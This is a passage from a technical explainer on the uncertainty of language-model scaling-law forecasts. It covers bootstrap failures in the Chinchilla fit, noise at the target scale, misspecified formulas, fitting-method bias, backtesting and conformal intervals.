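Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their data, so the Epoch AI team recovered it from a scatter plot in their paper. Each dot's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team excluded five runs with very little training data for their model size and refitted the law to the other 240.

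A pairs bootstrap with 4,000 resamples gave an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. The 80 per cent interval is therefore about 0.05 wide, some fifty times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of training runs, so an interval as narrow as 0.001 would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

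One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the code had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. In principle, averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it made improvements in the loss so small that the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped early. It also stopped early in the bootstrap, where each refit barely moved from its starting values. Thousands of artificial data sets therefore gave nearly the same answer, and the estimated uncertainty was almost zero.

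The early stop also distorted the estimates themselves. The published law implies training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 20, in line with their other two methods. The refit also gives about 20. It raises the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, and the exponent relating reducible loss to well-allocated compute from 0.15 to 0.18.

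Rounding added further error. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the value in its source-file comments is 0.2849. With 10¹¹ tokens of data, the rounding makes the data term of the law 13 per cent larger.

Even the corrected interval depends on which runs the fit includes. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back, the standard error of the exponent rose from 0.018 to 0.032. At 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their own fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

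A bootstrap measures how much the fitted values change when the data are resampled. If the optimiser is stuck, the values barely change, so the interval is narrow, as it would be with very good data. Forecasters can easily guard against this by starting the optimiser from several places and checking that it reaches the same minimum. They can also compare the interval's width with the width expected from the number of runs and their scatter. The published interval is narrower than expected by a factor of fifty.

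### The noise of the target run

A prediction interval for one large run must also include that run's own noise. If σ₀² is the noise variance at the target, the variance of the forecast error for that single run is

σ₀² + Σhᵢ²σᵢ²

The textbook formula uses s², the pooled variance of the small runs, for σ₀². In case B this gives a predictive standard deviation of 0.035 at 10²⁵ FLOP. But the noise already has a standard deviation of 0.04 at 10²² FLOP, and three more doublings bring it to 0.32 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The predictive standard deviation is then also about 0.32, nine times the textbook figure, and the uncertainty of the line contributes very little to it.

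The table shows how much the forecast range depends on the noise at scales beyond the data. Each range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast in log loss.

| Noise above 10²² FLOP | Noise at 10²⁵ | Predictive s.d. | 95% range for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0.018 | 0.035 | 1.66–1.91 |
| Stays at 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 1.57–2.02 |
| Grows by a factor of 1.4 per decade | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.40–2.25 |
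| Keeps doubling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.94–3.36 |

The noise in the last row is far too large for training loss. It would mean that two runs with different seeds often ended at least 30 per cent apart, when measured seed noise is around 0.1 per cent. But that much noise is ordinary for measures of capability. The standard deviations of METR's log time horizons, for example, range from 0.25 to 0.62.

No run at or below 10²² FLOP can show which row is right, because the last three rows agree on the noise at all five scales in the data and differ only at larger scales. Running a thousand seeds at each of the five scales would measure the existing trend almost perfectly but would not show whether it continues. Only repeated runs near the target could show that, and a developer who could afford them would not need the forecast.

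The noise trend is also uncertain. Even if the log of the noise follows a straight line all the way to 10²⁵ FLOP, the earlier design, with fifteen seeds at 10¹⁸ and fifteen at 10²⁰, gives the extrapolated noise a standard error of a factor of 2.3. The 95 per cent interval extends a factor of about 5 in each direction.

### Stating the assumption as a prior

The forecaster cannot determine the noise at the target from the data alone, so they have to assume something about it. Bayesian methods include that assumption in the calculation. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible curves and noise levels. The data then raise the probability of the combinations that fit well, and the forecast is an average over all combinations, weighted by their updated probabilities.

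Suppose the forecaster in case B thinks the noise above 10²² FLOP is equally likely to stay at 0.04 or to keep doubling. The predictive standard deviation is then 0.23, though half the probability lies in a much narrower range. The five runs don't change these odds, because they are equally likely under both possibilities.

Writing a realistic prior as a formula is difficult when curves can bend or even rise for a while. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a program that generates random scaling curves, with up to three breaks and sometimes a stretch where performance gets worse before it improves. They then trained a transformer on 1.6 million synthetic examples to take the first part of a curve and produce a probability distribution for the rest. The trained model can do the same for a real curve in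 a single step. The generating program is in effect the prior, and anyone can read its assumptions.

The prior assumes that the natural logarithm of the noise level is normally distributed with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, so typical noise is about 0.018 on an axis where most curves lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't include noise that grows steadily with scale. It also assumes no breaks after a final downward stretch, so if the visible part of a curve ends by improving, its current trend continues. Lee and colleagues made this choice because allowing for unforeseen breaks made the forecasts too vague to be useful. This is reasonable for their benchmarks, but a frontier forecaster may worry about such a break.

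On real curves, most of which relate performance to the amount of training data, the network's probabilities were generally better than those of standard Bayesian fits. On 192 language-model curves, its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.06, against about 0.10 or more for the alternatives. The standard fits assumed normal errors with the same variance along the whole curve, so a Bayesian method accounts for unequal noise only if its prior includes it.

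The five-run example needs only a small change to the method. The forecaster adds one parameter for how fast the noise changes with scale, another for whether that change continues beyond the largest run, and a prior for each. Other people can then substitute their own priors and see how much the forecast changes.

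## When the fitted curve has the wrong shape

Robust standard errors, bootstraps and weights deal with the scatter of runs around a curve. They assume that the true average loss follows the fitted formula. If the formula is wrong (misspecification), more runs bring the forecast closer to a wrong value and shrink the error bar around it.

### How a missing bend grows with distance

Suppose the forecaster fits a pure power law, which is a straight line in log loss, but the true losses follow the OpenEuroLLM curve from earlier, which has a floor of 1.030. The five runs at 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP have no noise. The line fits them well, with no residual larger than 0.009, or 0.9 per cent of the loss. The next table shows how far the line misses at larger scales, beside the standard errors that noise alone would cause. In case A the noise halves with each tenfold increase in compute, and in case B it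 doubles. In the last column every run has 0.1 per cent noise, which is typical of training loss.

| Target (FLOP) | True loss | Line's forecast | Miss in log loss | S.e., case A | S.e., case B | S.e., 0.1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.74 | 1.69 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.0010 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.0013 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.51 | 1.36 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0016 |
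| 10²⁷ | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.211 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.0023 |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the forecast misses by twice the standard error in case B, three times the standard error in case A, and more than sixty times the standard error with realistic seed noise. On the true curve, reaching the forecast loss of 1.36 would take about 87 times as much compute. Above about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the fitted line predicts losses below the floor, which no model can reach.

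The miss grows faster than the standard error. Over a limited range, a gentle bend looks like a parabola, c·(x − x̄)², added to the straight line. The best line through that parabola at the five compute levels is flat, at a height of 2c, so the residuals are 2c, −c, −2c, −c and 2c. At a distance of d decades from the centre of the data, the line misses by

c·(d² − 2)

For the target at 10²⁵ FLOP, d is 5 and the miss is 23c, which is 11.5 times the largest residual. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the ratio is 23.5. The standard error grows roughly in proportion to distance, while the miss grows with the square of distance. In the example, c is 0.0046, so the formula predicts a miss of 0.106 at 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the true miss.

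The textbook formula treats the misfit as random noise and gives a standard error of 0.016 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting 95 per cent interval extends 0.052 either side of the forecast, about half the forecast's error of 0.105. With ten noiseless runs at each scale, the error would stay the same and the interval would shrink to 0.008 either side.

The fitted exponent is also wrong, at 0.046 instead of 0.084. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving out the floor can easily lower the fitted exponent by more than a factor of two in practice.

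A bend may also explain part of the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who found a power of about 0.5. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Hoffmann loss formula to simulate 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Like Kaplan and colleagues, it left embeddings, the part of a model that turns tokens into lists of numbers, out of the parameter count. This makes the relation between best model size and compute curve at small sizes, and a straight line fitted to the simulated models has a slope close to 0.73. After a further thousandfold increase in compute, exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 give model sizes that differ by a factor of five. Porian and colleagues gave more weight to warm-up and tuning, as described earlier, and the two accounts can both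 be partly right.

### Curvature that looks like noise

Tests for unequal noise can give a false positive when a straight line is fitted to a curve that bends. Suppose the forecaster trains ten models at each of the five scales, every run has noise of 0.1 per cent, and the true losses follow the same curve with a floor. The residuals from a straight line are large at the ends and in the middle, and small in between. White's test statistic then averages about 9, well above its threshold of 5.99, so the test indicates unequal noise where there is none. Changing the weights in response would not fix the problem, which is the shape of the fitted curve.

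Plotting residuals against compute alone can hide a pattern too. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the OpenEuroLLM runs and found that the residuals rose with the amount of data for small models and fell with it for large ones. Small models trained on a lot of data can use about as much compute as large models trained on little, so these opposite trends would look like scatter on a plot against compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, lists three possible causes of patterned residuals: a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture and an artefact of the optimisation.

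Repeated runs can separate noise from misfit. The spread between repeats at one scale is noise, whatever the shape of the curve. If the average at that scale is further from the line than this noise can explain, the line has the wrong shape. With n runs spread evenly over k scales, m at each, the lack-of-fit test compares the two:

F = [m·Σ(ȳⱼ − ŷⱼ)²/(k − 2)] / [Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)²/(n − k)]

Here ȳⱼ is the average at scale j, ŷⱼ is the line's value there and yᵢⱼ is a single run. Two runs at each of the five scales, with 0.1 per cent noise, would give an F of around 200, well above the 5.4 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

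The bend is harder to detect when runs are noisier. In cases A and B, an estimate of c from one run per scale has a standard error of 0.0061, larger than the true value of 0.0046. The forecaster would need about fourteen runs at every scale for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bend that makes the forecast 10 per cent too low.

Because repeated runs share the same tuning errors, the test cannot distinguish a bend caused by badly tuned small models from a bend in the true curve. A bend caused by bad tuning should be fixed by tuning those models better, not by changing the formula.

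### Rival formulas for the loss

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds one term for model size to another for data. It therefore implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In the OpenEuroLLM runs, extra data helped large models more. Ajroldi and colleagues first tried adding a third term that depends on both quantities, but the fit needed a negative coefficient, which conflicts with the requirement that loss never rises with more data or a larger model. They then used a formula from *Skaling* (2026):

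L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, the coupled formula is the same as the older one, but the fit gave k = 0.41. On 1.7-billion-parameter models left out of the fits, the typical error was 0.0174 with the older formula and 0.0056 with the coupled one. These errors are about six times and two times the seed noise in the 50-million-parameter model. The difference is large for such a short extrapolation, since the held-out models were less than twice the size of the next largest.

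*Skaling* compares the two formulas on several collections of runs. On the points furthest from the fitted range, the older formula's error was 1.06 to 12.6 times the coupled formula's. But in one of seven tests on larger models, the older formula was slightly more accurate.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, reached a similar conclusion with about 1,000 models. Their formula, Farseer, lets both the size of the data term and its exponent change with model size, which takes nine constants instead of five. They tested it on six combinations of model size and data outside the grid used for fitting, including a model of 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the largest in that grid. Its average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Farseer's accuracy also depended on having data near the target. Its error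 on models of 6.4 billion parameters was 0.60 per cent when the fit included models of up to 1.9 billion, and 0.06 per cent when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* recommends dropping two-variable formulas. It fits a separate curve with a floor for each fixed model size or amount of data, and uses a small neural network to fill the gaps between runs. The network was more accurate than the two-variable formula on runs within the range of its data. A forecast beyond that range still needs a formula for the final curve.

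These comparisons favour formulas with an interaction between model size and data, but they do not establish which of those formulas is best. Farseer and the coupled formula both beat the older formula on runs somewhat larger than those in the fit, but nobody has shown that the two agree at a thousand times the compute.

### Bias from the fitting method alone

A simplified fitting procedure can give the curve the wrong shape even when the formula for the loss is right. One popular method, the second of the three that Hoffmann and colleagues used, fits a parabola at each compute budget and takes its lowest point as the best model size, as Bruwel and colleagues did. It then draws a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes.

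At a fixed compute budget, one term of the true loss falls with model size as N^(−α) and the other rises as N^β, because a larger model leaves less compute for data. The resulting curve is not a parabola, and it is symmetric around its minimum only if α and β are equal. Otherwise, the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies to one side of the true minimum.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias on noise-free simulated data. It used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each, to forecast the best amount of data at 10²⁴ FLOP. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, and model sizes from a sixteenth of the best size to sixteen times it, the forecast was 5.1 per cent too low. Narrowing the range to between half and double the best size reduced the error to 0.3 per cent. When one exponent was three times the other,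 the wider range gave an error of 23 per cent.

In these simulations the parabola missed by the same percentage at every budget, so the slope of the final line was right and the error did not grow as the line was extrapolated further. If the sampled sizes drift away from the best size as the budget increases, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows with every tenfold increase in budget. When the parabola's error was combined with this drift, errors reached 35 per cent.

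Czech and colleagues also reanalysed the runs behind Meta's Llama 3, using values they read off a published graph. At the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method recommended about 60 per cent more training data than a direct fit of the whole formula. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is much smaller than the error in the recommended amount of data because the loss changes little near the best allocation. The biases they had simulated accounted for wasting only 0.2 per cent of the compute. Most of the remaining waste disappeared when they removed compute budgets whose runs were off-centre or showed too little curvature to locate a minimum.

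Unlike Bruwel and colleagues, Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence that noise differed between budgets in six real experiments. In the experiments Czech and colleagues examined, the placement of the runs caused a measurable error, but unequal noise had no clear effect.

### When the runs cannot settle the curve

Even the right formula is of limited use if the runs cannot determine its constants. Many developers train all their models with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. If D = kN in every run, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes

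L = E + A·N^(−α) + (B·k^(−β))·N^(−β)

When α and β are close, the two shrinking terms decrease at almost the same rate, and the runs determine little more than their sum. The sum is enough to forecast a larger model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the runs, but forecasting a model with a different ratio requires the separate terms, so that forecast may be far off. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* proves that the condition number, which measures how hard it is to separate A from B, grows as the inverse square of the gap between α and β.

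The same paper tests the effect with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. A narrow design used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, while a grid design combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data. The narrow design fitted its own runs better, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variation against 95.3 per cent for the grid, but its typical error on held-out runs was higher, at 0.237 against 0.156. On Wikipedia text, with the same formula and training recipe, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, while the grid gave 0.68. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, these exponents lead to model sizes that differ by a factor of nine.

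The advantage of a grid may not generalize. In the paper's comparison of subsets of runs from ten public releases, some with much larger models, grid-like designs did better in only half the comparisons. A forecaster can still reduce the risk with little extra compute by using two widely separated ratios. The paper's example splits 20 runs evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked how far apart two forecasts can be when their curves fit the data almost equally well. They divided the space of possible constants into boxes and calculated a limit on how well any curve in each box could fit. They discarded the boxes where no curve could fit nearly as well as the best one, and split the rest further. This search finds the best fit to within a chosen margin, and the full range of forecasts from fits nearly as good. In one synthetic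 data set, two curves were within 1 per cent of the best fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

A 1 per cent difference in fit is far too small to show which curve is right. If a forecaster fits five constants to 50 runs by least squares, the usual 95 per cent confidence region includes every curve whose sum of squared residuals is up to about 27 per cent above the minimum.

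On four real sets of runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute. Part of that range comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fits were 2 to 180 per cent worse than the best possible. To address that part, Czech and colleagues propose searching over only the two exponents, α and β. Once those are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so OLS finds these three constants directly. In their example, this reduced the condition number from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to 11. The method makes the best fit easier to find but doesn't rule out other curves that fit nearly as well.

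The ranges from Mlodozeniec and Frei are not confidence intervals. Each run in their data has one seed, and they do not model how the best fit would change with different seeds.

### Formulas that allow bends

A smooth approach to a floor is only one way for a curve to depart from a straight line. A broken neural scaling law joins several power laws with gradual bends. With one bend, it is

L = E + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C^(c₁)/d)^|1/f|)^(−f)

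At small scales, where C^(c₁) is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. Far beyond the bend, the exponent is c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. The size of f determines how gradual the change is. This formula has six constants, so five runs cannot determine them.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended it to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and learning rate. On the upstream loss data of Hoffmann and colleagues, the typical extrapolation error was 0.4 per cent with the new formula and 1.7 per cent with the original one. The new formula extrapolated best in eight of nine language tests and 14 of 23 image-classification tests. Simpler versions that could, with enough bends, match any curve the full formula can usually predicted less well, so the advantage seems to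 come from the formula's assumptions about shape and not from extra flexibility.

The same study simulated a task on which small networks make no visible progress for hundreds of training steps and then improve quickly. The simulated points had no noise, as if the developer had averaged infinitely many seeds. Even then, extrapolation past a bend worked only when some of the fitted points were close enough to it. No formula can remove this limit, because curves with and without the bend pass through the same points until the bend is near. Repeating small runs can confirm a bend that has begun to show, but not one that lies at 100 times the scale.

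### When the relation itself changes

A forecast can also fail because the large model is a different kind of system from the small ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that changes in optimisation or the data distribution can alter the curve itself.

Some improvements in training methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design acts like 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who measures the benefit at the smaller scale and applies it to the OpenEuroLLM curve at 10²⁵ FLOP would predict a loss of 1.51, but the new design would reach 1.46. This 3 per cent error is about 20 times the standard error that ordinary seed noise would cause.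 If the benefit grows as a power of compute, a series of small runs with the new design would show a steeper line that the forecaster could extend. If it appears only above some scale, small runs would not reveal it.

Researchers disagree about how common such changes have been. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results and found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little to progress. A version in which progress came only from changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well as one with no progress at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained three kinds of model at several scales: a modern transformer, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers largely replaced. It reports that the modern transformer and the LSTM scale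 differently. It also treats the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' allocation to Hoffmann and colleagues' as a gain that depends on scale, although the exponent of the loss stayed the same. This example may partly reconcile the two papers, because a method based on changes in exponents could miss such a gain. Controlled training gives better evidence about particular methods. Published results cover more methods, but the models being compared differ in many ways at once.

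A curve with the wrong shape also distorts estimates of progress. Davidson thinks AI companies probably estimate progress by extending the scaling curve of their old methods to see how much compute those methods would have needed to match a new model. In the five-run example, using a straight line would make this compute estimate wrong by a factor of 87.

A further change can affect capability forecasts, because a model's score depends on how much computation it uses while answering as well as during training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In one, longer reasoning helps only up to about the largest amount of computation per task that the model used in training. In the other, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving beyond that amount. He measures compute extrapolation by its ceiling (the multiple of the training amount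 at which improvement stops) and its slope (the share of the expected gain that the model still achieves beyond the training amount). He thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains.

Fitting a line to the scores of older models implicitly holds this second input, computation per task, fixed. If a new model keeps improving as computation per task rises a hundredfold, its best score can lie far above the line even if the effect of training compute has not changed. A capability forecast therefore has to state how much computation the model may use per task.

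### Comparing the two errors

The training-loss evidence mostly supports the view that unequal noise matters little compared with the choice of formula. In the five-run example with ordinary seed noise, leaving out the floor causes an error of 10 per cent, while the standard error is only 0.5 per cent even if the largest run is four times as noisy as the others. In the OpenEuroLLM test, changing the formula reduced the error by 0.012, more than four times the seed noise. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the scatter around the data-dependent part of their fit shrank from 0.002 to 0.0004 bits per character as models grew. The part of the loss that depends only on model size was always above 0.21, so the scatter in the largest models was at most 0.2 per cent of the loss, whereas the older formula missed by 2.68 per cent on average.

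The opposing view is that the formula is hard to choose because the data are noisy and badly weighted. Lourie and colleagues used the same formula for every fit, but their estimates of the floor still varied widely between samples, so the choice of formula cannot explain the variation. They conclude, "The scaling law is there, but the statistical power is not." However, their runs had random hyperparameters, which makes them much noisier than repeats of a well-tuned run.

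The five-run example shows when each view is right. The table gives the typical error of the log forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP for a fitted straight line and a fitted curve with a floor, when the true losses follow the OpenEuroLLM curve. Only the fitted curve has the right shape. Its errors in the table are first-order approximations, which are rough when the noise is large.

| Noise | Line, equal weights | Line, correct weights | Curve with floor, equal weights | Curve with floor, correct weights |
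|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every run | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Case A | 0.110 | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| Case B | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.095 |

With noise of 0.1 per cent, fitting the correct formula, a curve with a floor, instead of a straight line reduces the error by a factor of 20, and weighting doesn't matter. In case B, a forecaster who weights every run equally does better with the straight line, because estimating the floor from noisy large runs adds more error than ignoring the bend does. Correct weights reverse that result by making the straight line worse and the curve with a floor better. A forecaster who compared the two formulas using equal weights would therefore choose the straight line.

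If the noise is the same at every scale and below about 2 per cent per run, the curve with a floor gives the smaller typical error. Well-tuned training losses have far less noise than that, so people forecasting them should worry about the formula first. Many capability measures are much noisier. Suppose five models are evenly spaced in log compute or release date, and the log of each one's time horizon has a standard deviation of 0.35, a typical value for METR's estimates. Three steps beyond the newest model, a straight-line forecast has a standard error of a factor of 1.8. A bend as large as the standard error of its own estimate would be too small to detect, but it would change the forecast by a factor of 8.6.

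## Testing a forecast on larger runs and reporting it

A forecaster can backtest a method on finished runs by hiding the largest ones, fitting the rest and forecasting the hidden ones. This shows how well the method would have predicted those runs, but it cannot reveal a bend that lies beyond the data.

### Running a backtest

1. Sort the runs by compute and choose a cut-off.
2. Fit the runs below the cut-off with the formula, axis and weights planned for the real forecast. Any choice that depends on the data, such as dropping an odd run, has to be made again without looking at the hidden runs.
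3. Forecast each hidden run, with a prediction interval.
4. Record the error with its sign, whether the result fell inside the interval, and the distance in decades of compute from the largest run in the fit.
5. Move the cut-off and repeat.

Suppose the forecaster's five runs lie exactly on the OpenEuroLLM curve, and the forecaster fits a straight line to log loss. The last row of the table is the real forecast, and the forecaster does not yet know its result.

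| Runs in the fit (FLOP) | Target | Distance (decades) | Error in log loss | 95% interval, either side | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸–10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 1 | −0.015 | 0.085 | Yes |
| 10¹⁸–10²⁰ | 10²² | 2 | −0.038 | 0.112 | Yes |
| 10¹⁸–10²¹ | 10²² | 1 | −0.023 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 10¹⁸–10²² | 10²⁵ | 3 | −0.105 | 0.061 | No |

All three backtests fall inside their intervals, but the real forecast still misses. The intervals are wide because a line fitted to three or four runs leaves only one or two degrees of freedom. The signed errors give a better warning than the number of hits, because every forecast is too low and the error grows with the distance extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* suggests combining held-out runs with repeated seeds, since the seeds show how much of an error could be noise.

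Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, backtested forecasts of how often the largest model in the public Pythia family, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, solves school mathematics problems. They fitted scaling laws to smaller models and earlier checkpoints, raising the compute limit step by step. When the model got up to 100 attempts per problem, the forecast error levelled off once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The remaining error was about 10 per cent of the negative log of the success rate, which for a true rate of 20 per cent means a forecast of about 17 or 23 per cent.

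One of their formulas predicts success from the probability that a model assigns to written reference solutions. Its constants were already stable when fitted to models five orders of magnitude below the target, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the other formulas. Stable constants therefore do not show that a forecast is accurate. A developer using this formula before training the target model would also have to forecast the probability that model will assign to the reference solutions.

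### Why random cross-validation answers another question

Random cross-validation hides a random fifth of the runs, fits the rest and repeats until every run has been hidden once. Most hidden runs fall between smaller and larger fitted runs, so the test measures how well the curve interpolates. In the straight-line example, with ten noiseless runs at each scale, it would give a typical error of about 0.8 per cent, although the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is 10 per cent too low.

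*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) applied both kinds of test to nine collections of runs. With the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the typical error on the Farseer runs was 0.9 per cent in random cross-validation and 2.2 per cent on the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The high-compute runs were harder to predict in eight of the nine collections. In the ninth, the error was 20 per cent in the random test and 9 per cent on the high-compute runs. Many models in that collection trained on the same text up to 9,000 times, and the formula has no term for repetition. Its largest errors are probably on the runs with heavy repetition, which need not be the ones that used the most compute.

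### What a few backtests show about coverage

Coverage, the share of results that fall inside their intervals, takes many tests to measure. Even if ten independent results all fall inside their 90 per cent intervals, the true coverage could be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating a coverage near 90 per cent with a standard error of 5 points takes about 36 independent tests.

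Backtests on one family of models are far from independent, because every cut-off uses the same small runs and several cut-offs often share a target. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted a single final model, so an unusual result for that model would have affected all their tests. Testing the method on another family, with its own data and training recipe, therefore provides more evidence than testing another cut-off.

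### Widening an interval with past errors

Bryant and Liu turn backtest errors into an interval by conformal prediction, which estimates the size of likely errors from past errors instead of from a noise formula. They sort the runs by compute, fit the 40 per cent that used the least, and record the error in log loss for every run above that cut. They raise the cut in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 85 per cent, and pool all the errors. Subtracting roughly the 95th and 5th percentiles of these errors from the log of a new forecast gives a 90 per cent interval. If past forecasts were consistently too low, the whole interval moves up.

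The method assumes that the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. Pooling errors from short and long extrapolations makes this doubtful for a distant target. A forecaster can use only errors from the same distance, but Bryant and Liu's formula requires at least 19 errors for a 90 per cent interval, and there are rarely that many. The five runs allow only one test at three decades, in which a line fitted to the two smallest runs is used to forecast the largest. Its error is −0.055, about half the error of the real forecast at the same distance. These errors are not exchangeable even at the same distance, because the gap between the line and the curve also depends on which runs are in the fit.

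With only a few tests, the forecaster can divide each error by the standard deviation stated for that forecast. In the example, this ratio is 2.3 for both one-decade tests and 4.3 for the two-decade test. Multiplying the stated standard deviation at 10²⁵ FLOP by 4.3 raises it from 0.019 to 0.083. An interval of two of the larger standard deviations on either side of the forecast would contain the true loss. This interval is much better than the original but still too narrow, because the correction assumes that the ratio stops growing after two decades, and it reaches 5.5 at three.

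### Evidence from a thousand scaling laws

The broadest test of loss forecasts is in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025). They collected training losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, using the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. For each family, they held out the models with the most parameters, fitted the formula to the losses of the others and compared its forecast with the held-out models' losses from the later part of training.

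The best typical error was about 4 per cent, compared with an average error of 18 per cent from assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one. Choshen and colleagues consider 4 per cent good enough for choosing between designs, since they found no widely adopted change that was expected to bring a smaller improvement. But it is a large error for a frontier forecast, because reducing the loss by 4 per cent on the OpenEuroLLM curve just above 10²² FLOP takes about three times as much compute.

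Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting a scaling law to at least five models. Adding more models usually improved the forecast, even when the new ones were no larger. Including models closer in size to the target also helped, but not reliably. In the Pythia family, forecasts for a model 34 times larger could still be good, but including one anomalous model with 2.8 billion parameters made them worse, and cross-validation did not identify it. The researchers prefer training models of several sizes to repeating seeds at one size. That may improve the fitted curve, but it does not measure the noise at each scale.

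Using checkpoints from throughout training, not just final losses, made the forecasts substantially more accurate. Excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens also helped, lowering the error for some model families from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. The earlier warning about checkpoints still applies to the standard error.

Choshen and colleagues attribute the 4 per cent limit partly to variation between random restarts, which they put at up to 3.5 per cent, drawing on work from 2021. Seed noise in the 50-million-parameter OpenEuroLLM model was about 0.1 per cent. Later tests on models that share one careful recipe have also had much smaller errors. The coupled formula from *Skaling* had an average error of 0.60 per cent on 112 of the higher-compute Farseer runs. However, some recent errors are still large. Bryant and Liu's own formula missed the highest-compute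 runs by 6.3 per cent when they refitted Porian and colleagues' runs with a long warm-up, a setting that had hurt the small models. A forecaster should therefore take the expected error from backtests on similar runs, not from a general figure for scaling laws.

### Published forecasts for large runs

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made loss forecasting well known. OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to forecast the model's final loss on internal code. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate but gives no error figure or interval. It also forecast GPT-4's success on programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, leaving out the 15 hardest problems and grouping the others by difficulty. The forecasts worked for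 most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a forecast of the largest model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test. The scaling runs used up to 10²² FLOP, and the largest model used 3,800 times as much. Meta first predicted the probability that the model would give to the correct answers, then converted it into accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low. Both examples show that a forecast can succeed across three or four orders of magnitude of compute, but they are little evidence of how often forecasts succeed, because a developer has less reason to publish one that failed.

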